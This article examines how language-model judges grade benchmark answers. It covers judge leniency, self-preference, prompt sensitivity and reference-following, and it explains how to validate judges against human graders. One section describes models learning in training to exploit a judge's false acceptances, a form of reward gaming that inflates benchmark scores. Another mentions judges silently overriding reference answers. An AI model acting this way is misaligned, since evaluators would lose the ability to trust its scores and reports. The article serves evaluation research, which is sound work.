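If a model scores 93% on the 1,000 reasoning questions in CharXiv's validation set, the judge has marked 70 answers wrong. If 10 of those answers were actually correct, the score is one point too low, and one in seven of the model's apparent errors isn't an error. Those 10 mistakes could also erase a one-point lead over another model. In 2024, when GPT-4o led with 47.1% and had 529 answers marked wrong, 10 false rejections would have been a much smaller share of the apparent errors.

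Faulty reference answers have a similar effect. Garre and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks to defects in the reference answers. A database of CharXiv results from the Stanford AIMS Lab contains a likely example. The question asks for the names in a legend, in order, and the reference answer is "simulated microlensing, 'random source, simulated CV", with a stray quotation mark before "random". None of the 37 models in the database received credit. Reka Flash gave the same three names in the same order without the quotation mark, so the judge seems to have rejected a matching answer. The reference answer may also list the names in the wrong order, because three other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put "random source" last.

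The database also suggests that the judge can be inconsistent. For a question whose reference answer is "Yield", the database lists "yield" as correct for Claude 3 Opus but incorrect for Phi-3 Vision. Capitalisation alone can't explain the different verdicts, though the full responses may have differed in ways the database doesn't show.

### One benchmark name, several scorers

CharXiv scores don't always come from the benchmark's original scoring method. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (Soarez, Ferreira et al., 2026) applied the 5% rule to CharXiv's numeric questions. That rule accepts an answer of 1,450 when the reference is 1,500, but under the original instructions GPT-4o should reject it.

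Soarez and colleagues report that their model scored 33.6% on the reasoning questions. Their results table lists this beside the 29.2% that Wang and colleagues published for InternVL Chat V1.5, whose answers GPT-4o graded under the stricter rule. The gap of 4.4 points is 44 questions out of 1,000. Wang and colleagues' percentages imply that 461 of those questions have numeric answers, so the looser rule could explain the whole gap only if nearly one in ten of the model's numeric answers was wrong but within 5% of the correct value. That seems unlikely because many correct answers are short numbers such as 0.6, where the nearest wrong answer with one decimal place is 17% off, though the rule could still explain part of the gap. The model's 6.2-point lead over LLaVA-CoT, which the team trained and tested as its own baseline, is probably a fairer comparison.

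The Stanford database describes the scoring of CharXiv's reasoning questions as "exact-match", but its examples contradict this. For the reference answer "Histogram of error by IHR (t_3)", it lists as correct two answers ending in "(t₃)" and "(t(3))", and one from GPT-4o in which the letter t is missing. Exact match would have rejected all three, so the marks probably came from a model judge. Anyone relying on the description would expect many more false rejections than the data contain.

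Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Keep Images in Sight* scores MathVista with fixed extraction rules and no model judge, although the original protocol used GPT-4 to extract answers. Two scores on the same chart benchmark may therefore not be comparable if they were produced by different scorers.

### Checks of chart judges against people

In *Beyond Single Plots*, Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026) compared three judges with a human grader before choosing one for PolyChartQA, a benchmark of questions about images that contain several charts. They sampled 100 questions and had each judge mark the answers from seven models. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement with the human grader across those models, with and without the correction for chance.

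| Judge | Agreement with the human | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93–98% | 0.73–0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89–99% | 0.65–0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81–93% | 0.46–0.84 |

The judge's agreement with the human depended heavily on which model's answers it was marking. Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the human on 8 of 100 answers from Pixtral 12B but on 19 from Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. Checking only Pixtral's answers would have made Gemini look like a much better judge.

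Efat and colleagues also had a person mark every answer to the 519 human-written questions, so readers can see how each judge changes the scores.

| Tested model | Human | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.5% | 68.0% | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 65.7% | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 59.0% | 63.2% | 67.4% |
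| Pixtral 12B | 53.2% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.2% | 20.6% | 24.1% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 22.5% | 30.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 12.3% | 11.6% | 12.9% | 17.0% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order as the human, but their scores are less reliable than their rankings. As a judge, Gemini roughly doubles Llama's score. It marked about 78 more of Llama's answers correct than the human did, and 22 more of its own. Llama had far more wrong answers that could be accepted, and the extra marks equal about 18% of the answers the human rejected for Llama and 14% for Gemini. Relative to the number of rejected answers, Gemini was therefore only slightly more lenient toward the weaker model.

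Claude, the judge that Efat and colleagues chose, stayed within 2.5 points of the human score for every model in the table. It matched the human score less closely on ChartGemma, a model built for charts that was not among the seven in the initial check. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, ChartGemma scored 23.5% from the human and 19.1% from Claude. Evaluators who add a new kind of model to a benchmark should therefore recheck the judge on that model's answers.

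*ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge on a harder task, in which a model has to rebuild the whole table of data behind a chart. GPT-4o scores the rebuilt table from 0 to 1. Unlike CharXiv's judge, it receives the chart as well as the reference table. Human annotators scored tables for about 100 charts using the same instructions.

GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86 for the best model, a version of IBM's Granite Vision trained on ChartNet, and at 0.62 for the weak baseline, LLaVA 1.6. Kondic and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored low-quality tables slightly more leniently than people did. As with PolyChartQA, the judge and the annotators ranked the models in the same order, though there were only three models.

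Correlation is a weak test of a judge's accuracy, because a judge whose scores were all 0.1 above the human scores would still correlate perfectly with them. The lower correlation for LLaVA may also exaggerate the judge's problems. If most of LLaVA's tables were poor, their scores would have covered a narrow range, and even small disagreements would have reduced the correlation. Scoring a table also leaves more to the judge's discretion than scoring a short answer does. The instructions allow "minor formatting/rounding differences" but don't say how large a difference counts as minor.

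### A range for each chart

*Chartography* sets the tolerance in the reference answer instead of leaving it to the judge. Its 100 questions come from professionals who read such charts at work, including doctors, engineers and traders. When an answer requires a visual estimate, the question writer sets a range that a professional could reasonably read from the chart, and three other experts check it. Of the reference answers, 51 contain ranges, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are categories, such as an item or a ranking.

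Garre and colleagues give two examples that show why one percentage tolerance can't suit every chart. On a map of wind speeds, the reference answer is 150 mph and the acceptable range is 140 to 150. The 5% rule would accept 142.5 to 157.5, so it would reject 141, which the experts allow, and accept 155, which they don't. On a children's growth chart with fine gridlines, the acceptable range is half a centimetre either way. For a height of 110 cm, the 5% rule would allow 5.5 cm either way, 11 times as much.

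The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the question, the response and the reference answer with its range, but not the chart. It takes the last answer the model committed to and checks whether the number falls inside the range. Garre and colleagues argue that this makes most verdicts mechanical and stops the judge from substituting its own reading. That seems right, and a program could do the comparison just as well once the number was extracted. They also point out that Gemini 3.5 Flash grades its own answers when it is the model under test.

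A question with several parts earns a mark only if every part is correct. A model that gets two of three quantities right scores 0, whereas *ChartQAPro* would give it two thirds of a mark if the answer were a list. The best model scored 45.0% on *Chartography*. The ranges may be one reason why this is so far below 93% on CharXiv, but the questions are also harder. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model failed it in a meaningful way.

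Setting ranges takes expert time, which may be why the benchmark has only 100 questions. An early round of question writing produced submissions with no range, so the team had to revise its instructions. Ranges also have strict cutoffs, so 140 mph passes while 139 fails. But the experts set the cutoffs for each chart before any model answers, and anyone who disagrees with a verdict can see which limit the judge applied.

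## Systematic biases of model judges that have a reference answer

In *Chartography*, experts set an acceptable range for each estimate in advance, which leaves the judge little to decide. Most benchmarks leave more to the judge, whose mistakes may then follow a pattern. A judge is biased if its errors depend on something other than whether the answer is correct, such as which model wrote the response, how confident the response sounds, or which judge the evaluator chose.

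Biased errors can distort a ranking of models more than random ones. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers no matter which model wrote them, every model loses about 2% of its score and the ranking stays the same. If it rejects 4% of one model's correct answers and none of another's, it can reverse a close ranking.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt, sensitivity to the order of the responses, and "knowledge bias" as systematic errors of model judges. But in much of the research on bias, the judges had no reference answer and had to pick the better of two replies. Some of these biases should shrink or disappear when the judge has a reference answer. For example, order bias can't arise when the judge reads only one response.

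### Strict and lenient judges

Judges can differ greatly in strictness when they grade the same work. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries. For 35 of the problems, human experts and four language models both graded solutions from seven AI systems. The experts included national team leaders and former olympiad medallists.

| Tested system | Human experts | Llama 4 as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
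|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1% | 94.7% | 72.4% | 71.7% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8% | 96.2% | 74.3% | 85.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 98.1% | 85.0% | 83.2% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4% | 92.7% | 63.4% | 76.5% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% | 41.6% | 31.4% | 38.7% |
| OLMo 3 Think | 45.2% | 70.2% | 44.3% | 35.2% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1% | 46.2% | 23.5% | 6.6% | 19.9% |

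Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 31.4% to 72.2%, depending on the judge. Chance is very unlikely to explain this 41-point gap. Each score has a standard error of about 8 points because there were only 35 problems, but most of that error comes from which problems were sampled, and every judge graded the same ones.

The judges agreed with the experts more closely on rankings than on scores. All four judges put the same four systems on top and Phi-4 last, as the experts did. But the experts ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while three judges ranked GPT-5 first and the fourth judge, GPT-4.1, ranked DeepSeek first.

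An evaluator can't fix these scores by adding or subtracting a constant for each judge, because the same judge can err in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored Gemini 36 points lower than the experts did but GPT-5 five points higher. Averaging the judges doesn't reliably help either. Their average for Claude was 46.0%, close to the experts' 46.8%, but their average was 16 points too low for Gemini and 10 points too high for GPT-5. Google recommends running at least two models on the same output when auditing judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. This is a good way to notice disagreement, but the *MathNet* results show that the average of several judges can still be wrong.

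These judges graded whole solutions. Wen and colleagues print a grading prompt that includes the official solution and the final answer, and allows scores of 7, 6, 1 or 0. A solution with minor gaps gets 6 points, and one with substantial but partial progress gets 1. Deciding whether a single gap is minor can therefore change the score from 6 to 1. A judge that only compares final answers doesn't have to make this decision.

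Judges seem to differ less on short answers. On the chart questions from Efat and colleagues, the three judges' scores differed by about 7 points for the best model and 13 for Llama 3.2. Even on a benchmark with short answers, it is therefore unsafe to compare two models that were scored by different judges.

### Self-preference or a correct preference?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from itself or from related models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers are often better than the alternatives. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions with objectively correct answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders to cancel out order bias.

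On MATH-500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen2.5 model (72 billion parameters) preferred its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four. Its answer will then be correct in about 96.5% of the pairs where it prefers its own.

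The 86% doesn't prove favouritism either, because a model that made a mistake on a problem may find the same kind of mistake convincing in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, its preference for its own answer can't be due to having written it.

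The control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies, and 98.8% on MATH-500. These averages understate the bias that remains in some models, because several judges preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets the judges that still favoured themselves. On MATH-500, 7 of the 11 judges showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers. But the largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and still showed an excess of 20 points after the control. That result comes from only 20 questions, but the model had a similar excess on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Llama 3.3 had a slightly larger one.

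These experiments gave the judge no reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving judges human-written reference answers reduces self-preference.

The *MathNet* scores show no clear favouritism towards related models, even though the judges had to grade whole solutions. DeepSeek-V3 scored the newer DeepSeek model 10 points lower than the experts did. Contrary to the experts, GPT-4.1 scored GPT-5 11.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro, but DeepSeek-V3, which is related to neither model, gave GPT-5 a similar lead of 12.6 points. GPT-4o gave it a lead of 28.6 points, so favouritism may have played some part there. GPT-5 judged the full benchmark and gave itself 69.3%, compared with 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

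The chart scores from Efat and colleagues support the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored its own answers 0.4 points higher than the human grader did, and scored those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash more than 2 points lower. GPT-4.1 and Gemini also scored Claude the most generously of the three models, so the cause is more likely something about Claude's answers than self-preference.

### Length, confidence and style

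Judges tend to reward qualities that make a response look good. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour responses that are longer, well formatted and free of expressions of uncertainty. Krumdick and colleagues also list tone. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance warns that judges may reward long and confident responses even when they are inaccurate.

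Much of the research on judge bias concerns judging overall quality, where length and tone can plausibly count as merits. They don't affect whether an answer matches a reference, such as whether 2√2 equals √8. If the judge first copies out the final answer and then compares it with the reference, as the prompt for Humanity's Last Exam requires, the style of the response should have little effect on the comparison.

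Style can still affect extraction, because a long or hedged response may contain several possible answers. Rejecting an answer because it is hedged is a bias only if the benchmark allows hedged answers.

Google's guidance also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. The equivalent in answer matching is to extract the answer in a separate call, as MathVista does, so that the judge never sees the full response. The response's length and tone then can't affect the judge, although they can still affect the extractor.

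An evaluator could test whether style still biases a judge that has the reference answer by putting the same final answer into a short response, a long one and a hesitant one. If the judge gives stable verdicts on repeated runs, any difference in verdict between the three must come from the style, because the answer is equally correct in each.

### When the judge would have answered differently

A judge may be unable to solve the problem it is grading. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Six models answered them, and three people with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges under three conditions: with no reference answer, with one the judge had written itself, and with one written or corrected by people.

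The table shows two judges' agreement with the human marks. The scores seem to be corrected for chance, because raw agreement of 0.21 on a yes-or-no question would be far worse than guessing.

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
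| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Without a good reference, both judges graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With a human reference, they graded those questions about as well as the others. The quality of the reference mattered more than the strength of the judge. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters agreed with people more often with human references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

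But this works only if the judge follows the reference. Lee and colleagues tested that by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement was either plausible, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same dataset. The judge then graded one response that agreed with the new reference and one that gave the original answer. To follow the reference, it had to accept the first and reject the second.

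The next table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was random.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Half of the responses agreed with the reference in the prompt, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o and the standard Qwen model scored no higher than that. Lee and colleagues found that the most common failure was rejecting a response that matched the replaced reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 27% of the responses that contradicted the reference. The effect was stronger for stable, well-known facts than for facts that change quickly, which is consistent with the judges relying on what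 they had learned in training.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem. Their results support this for model size, since some larger Qwen models were more affected than smaller ones. But the problem looks much less serious for recent reasoning models than their conclusion suggests. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the standard one.

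*Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge even when the prompt contained the correct answer, and suggests that newer models may be worse. Its evidence about newer models is indirect. On tasks that require a model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 showed the largest drop when the prompt contained conflicting information. This seems to mean that the prompt disrupted what the model knew, which would make it more likely to follow a reference answer, not less. GPT-5's results as a judge are better evidence of how newer models treat reference answers.

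A random name is also an extreme test, because real reference answers are rarely absurd. A more realistic conflict occurs when the reference answer is correct and the judge gets the question wrong. To cover this case, Lee and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference. The judges apparently had little trouble following a reference they would have disagreed with, as long as it was sensible. This agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' results on questions that the judges got wrong.

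A smaller risk remains when the judge and the tested model make the same mistake. If the judge relies on its own answer instead of the reference, it may accept the matching wrong answer and reject a correct one from a different model. Related models may share more mistakes, so this could look like self-preference even though the judge isn't responding to who wrote the answer.

Ignoring the reference can occasionally produce the right verdict. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 model-written reference answers in MT-Bench, the set of chat questions introduced by Zheng and colleagues, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that follows it will reject every correct answer. But it still seems better for the judge to follow the reference and flag suspected errors separately, so that a person can correct the benchmark for every model at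 once. If the judge overrides some references without reporting it, nobody can tell whether a score is based on the reference or on the judge's own answer.

### The wording of the prompt

A judge's prompt sets the grading standard, including whether rounding is allowed. The prompt's wording is a source of error when rephrasing the same standard changes how accurately the judge applies it.

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o in the experiment with replaced references. On SciQ with random replacements, accuracy fell by 48.7 points with the standard prompt. A more direct instruction reduced the drop to 34.1 points, while adding worked examples made almost no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points. Explicit reasoning seems to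 have given GPT-4o more room to argue against an absurd reference. Letting the judge reason first is therefore not safe for every model and every kind of question, even though the reasoning version of Qwen3 did better in the same experiment.

The evidence on self-preference is similarly mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, this benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

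Google's guidance recommends grading the same output several times, because large swings in the verdicts suggest that the grading instructions are ambiguous. But a judge can be consistent and still biased, for example if it always rejects "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Careful wording also doesn't make judges interchangeable. The 41-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 arose even though the four judges appear to have used the same grading prompt.

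### Why bias matters more in training

Some judges accept responses that contain no real answer. In one-off scoring, this error affects the result only as often as the tested model happens to trigger it. If the judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of a model's responses, the model's score rises by 0.5 percentage points.

When the judge provides the reward during training, the same error can become more common. Each false acceptance trains the model to produce more responses of that kind, which the judge then also rewards. A weakness that affected one response in 200 at the start could later affect a large share of them. Biases towards length or confidence can spread in the same way, because training shifts the model's style towards what the judge rewards. Roytburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about self-preference contaminating training.

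An otherwise sound benchmark can give a model too high a score if the developer trained the model with the same judge that the benchmark uses, because the model may have learned to produce responses that this judge wrongly accepts. Using a different judge for the final score reduces the risk, although the two judges may share a weakness.

### How much room short answers leave for bias

Evaluators can argue that most of these biases hardly matter when the judge only has to compare a short answer with a reference. If two answers are plainly the same or plainly different, tone and authorship have little effect on the verdict. Tests by Lee and colleagues support this. With unaltered references, GPT-4o's accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.1%, and GPT-5's was between 97.6% and 100%. If a judge is wrong about only 2% of a model's responses, its biases together can't move that model's score by more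 than 2 percentage points.

But those tests used responses that clearly agreed or disagreed with the reference. Judges have much more room for error on borderline answers. Even gpt-oss-120b, one of the best judges in the ICLR *VerifyBench*, got 12% of the hard cases wrong. The chart study also found large errors, even though its answers were short. Gemini 2.0 Flash roughly doubled Llama 3.2's score in that study.

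The reply is convincing when a strong recent judge grades plain numbers, but less so for text answers and complicated expressions, and it doesn't apply to whole solutions. When the judge has a reference, leniency seems a greater danger than self-preference, because the largest errors in the chart study came from a judge that was lenient toward almost every model.

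## Checking a model judge against human graders

An evaluator can measure a judge's leniency only by comparing its verdicts with grades from another source. In a validation study, people grade a sample of the responses the judge has scored, and the evaluator counts how often their grades differ from the judge's.

### Designing the study

The sample should come from the responses that the judge will score. It should include responses from every tested model, because a judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, as the PolyChartQA results showed.

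The evaluator should also settle the judge's prompt and settings before the study begins. Otherwise they may adjust the prompt until the judge fits the human labels in the study, and agreement on new responses will be lower. *VeRA* (2026), a method for generating new versions of reasoning problems, shows how this can happen. Its judge sees five trials, two with the right answer and three with altered answers, and a problem passes only if the judge classifies enough of them correctly. On 50 competition problems with human judgements, a pass mark of four gave one false acceptance and three false rejections, while a pass mark of five gave no false acceptances but 14 false rejections. Four is a sensible choice, but it was chosen using the same 50 problems, so its error rate on new problems is probably a little higher.

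*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a design for checking a judge of proofs against human graders. The team fixes the judge's prompts, settings and outputs, and the sampling, before anyone looks at a human label. The graders have doctorates in mathematics or similar expertise, and they receive the problem, the reference solution and the response. They can call a response "unjudgeable" if a defect in any of these prevents a reliable decision. The team also measures how often two human graders agree with each other, because 93% agreement between the judge and people would be excellent if people agreed with each other 94% of the time, but less impressive if they agreed 99% of the time.

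Graders should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, auditors reviewed 50 of the judge's proof scores together with its reasons and accepted 45. Readers can overlook a mistake when the explanation is plausible, so graders who had scored the proofs independently might well have agreed with the judge less often.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, had five people label 600 items blind. They were unanimous on 85.5%, and pairwise Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. In a separate check of 220 items, one person disagreed with the automated labels on 35, in every case because the response had not been extracted correctly. Evaluators who sort disagreements by cause can tell whether to fix the extraction or the judgement.

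### Agreement, kappa, precision and recall

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which the judge and the human graders give the same verdict. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the share of answers that the human graders accept times the share that the judge accepts, plus the share that the graders reject times the share that the judge rejects.

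Suppose a strong model gives 1,000 responses, 950 of them correct, and the human graders make no mistakes in marking them. The table compares three possible judges.

| | Accepts everything | Errs both ways | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 950 | 925 | 900 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 25 | 50 |
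| Agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The judge that accepts every answer has a chance agreement of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Its observed agreement is also 0.95, so its kappa is zero. Only kappa and specificity show that this judge does no grading, because its precision and recall are both high.

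Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how many answers are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If half of the tested model's answers are correct, the judge's agreement with human graders is 94% and its kappa is 0.88. If 95% are correct, agreement rises to 97.6% but kappa falls to 0.78, even though the judge is equally good in both cases. A difference in kappa between two tested models therefore doesn't prove that the judge handles one of them worse.

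The four counts in the table are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge matched human annotations 84% of the time. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the judge is too strict, too lenient or neither. The paper also reports that three model judges agreed with one another on 89.4% of answers, but models can agree because they make the same mistake.

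### How many responses to label

The next table shows what different sample sizes can establish when the judge and the graders agree on 95% of the sample. The last two columns instead show how well the study measures false acceptance when only 5% of the responses are wrong.

| Responses labelled | 95% confidence interval for agreement | Wrong answers in the sample | Upper limit on false-acceptance rate if the judge rejects them all |
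|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.8% to 97.8% | 5 | 45% |
| 200 | 91.0% to 97.3% | 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.2% | 50 | 6% |

A sample of 100 is enough to rule out a very inaccurate judge, but too small to show that a judge is accurate enough to separate two models whose scores differ by one point. It is even weaker evidence about false acceptances, since a judge that accepts nearly half of all wrong answers could still, by luck, reject all five wrong answers in the sample. MathVista's check of 200 examples had a similar limitation.

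These intervals assume independent errors. If the sample contains eight responses to each question, the judge may make the same mistake on all eight, so 200 such responses provide less information than 200 responses to different questions.

Evaluators often save effort by checking only the answers that the judge rejected, which misses every false acceptance. Such an audit would find no errors in the judge that accepts everything, because there would be no rejected answers to check. For the judge that errs both ways, the audit would find the 25 false rejections but miss the 25 false acceptances. Crediting the 25 rejected answers would then raise the model's score from 95%, its true accuracy, to 97.5%.

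A better way to save effort is to sample accepted and rejected answers separately. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 responses, and people check all 100 rejections and a random 100 of the acceptances. They find 20 correct answers among the rejections and 2 wrong ones among the acceptances. Agreement within this sample is 89%, but that figure heavily overweights rejections. Each checked acceptance represents nine responses, so the estimate for the whole set is 18 false acceptances and 20 false rejections, or 96.2% agreement. The estimate of 18 rests on only 2 errors in 100, so anything from about 5 to 63 false acceptances is plausible.

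### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics comes with an agreed pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one for deciding when a model can replace human annotators. The test compares the model with each person in turn:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 items.
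2. The evaluator leaves out one person, say Ana. For each item, the evaluator calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with Ana.
3. The model gets a point for the item if its share is at least as high as Ana's. Ana gets a point if her share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point. Dividing the points by the number of items gives each a score between 0 and 1.
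4. The evaluator subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ana's score, because the model is cheaper than a person. A statistical test then checks whether the model's score is significantly higher than what remains. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats this with each person left out, correcting for the number of tests. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it can replace human annotators.

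Suppose Ana and two other graders mark 100 responses as correct or incorrect, and the judge gives the same verdict as Ana on 90. On the other ten, the two remaining graders side with Ana on five, side with the judge on three, and disagree with each other on two. The 90 matching verdicts and the two split ones are ties, which count for both Ana and the judge, so the judge scores 0.95 and Ana 0.97. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the judge only has to score significantly above 0.77, so it easily wins this comparison.

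At least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on nine of ten datasets. Those datasets involve tasks such as rating summaries and labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where the annotators' collective opinion is a reasonable substitute for the truth. On a mathematics benchmark, one verdict is usually right whatever most graders think. If two graders overlook a missing solution and the judge notices it, the judge loses the point. For such cases, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that replaces the remaining annotators with the known right label or the label of one trusted expert. They suggest an allowance of zero if the aim is to show that a model outperforms people.

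The standard test also works badly when the tested model is strong. Suppose 95 of 100 responses are correct, and the judge that accepts everything is compared with three flawless graders. The judge ties with each grader on 95 responses and loses on five, so it scores 0.95 and each grader scores 1.00. It passes with the expert allowance and with the stricter allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the most common label can pass, and they propose giving rare labels more weight. If the wrong responses as a group count as much as the correct ones, the judge's score falls to 0.5 and it fails.

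A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures whether the panel's agreement drops. The measure corrects for chance and, by default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. When the graders agree perfectly, no rise is allowed, so the judge that accepts everything would fail. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

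Omar and colleagues contrast their target tasks with checking a mathematical answer, where a ground truth exists. When there is a ground truth, it seems better to establish the right verdict carefully and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Matching a typical grader is a low standard if that grader is careless, and an allowance of 0.2 is much larger than the gaps between leading models.

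### When the human labels are wrong

A validation study usually treats the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out what happens if they contain errors. If graders accept a share s of correct answers and a share a of wrong ones, and the tested model's true accuracy is θ, the accuracy they report is off by

a(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

Suppose the true accuracy is 95%, and graders accept 98% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. They will report 93.3%, which is 1.7 points too low. Labelling more responses doesn't reduce this error, because the graders keep making the same kinds of mistake.

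Human graders' mistakes can make a judge look less accurate than it is. If human graders reject 67 of 1,000 responses but 19 of those are correct, a perfect judge would accept the 19 and appear to have a specificity of only 72%. Evaluators should therefore have someone re-examine every disagreement without knowing which verdict came from the judge. They should also recheck some agreements, since the judge and the grader may have made the same mistake.

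Labels from another model, such as the GPT-4o verdicts that Huang and colleagues used, raise the same problem. If a judge shares the labelling model's errors, its measured accuracy will be too high.

Automatic matching can also produce bad labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. The labels for its mathematics questions came from comparing GPT-4o's responses with reference answers. One question asks for 0.72666... as a fraction. The response labelled correct gives 242/333, which is 0.726726..., and the other gives 8/11. Both are wrong, so a judge's preference between them doesn't show whether it can recognise the correct answer.

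### Wrong reference answers

A judge and a human grader who both follow a wrong reference answer will agree perfectly and both give the wrong mark. A validation study that gives graders the reference answer measures how faithfully the judge applies it. To check the reference itself, someone has to solve the problem.

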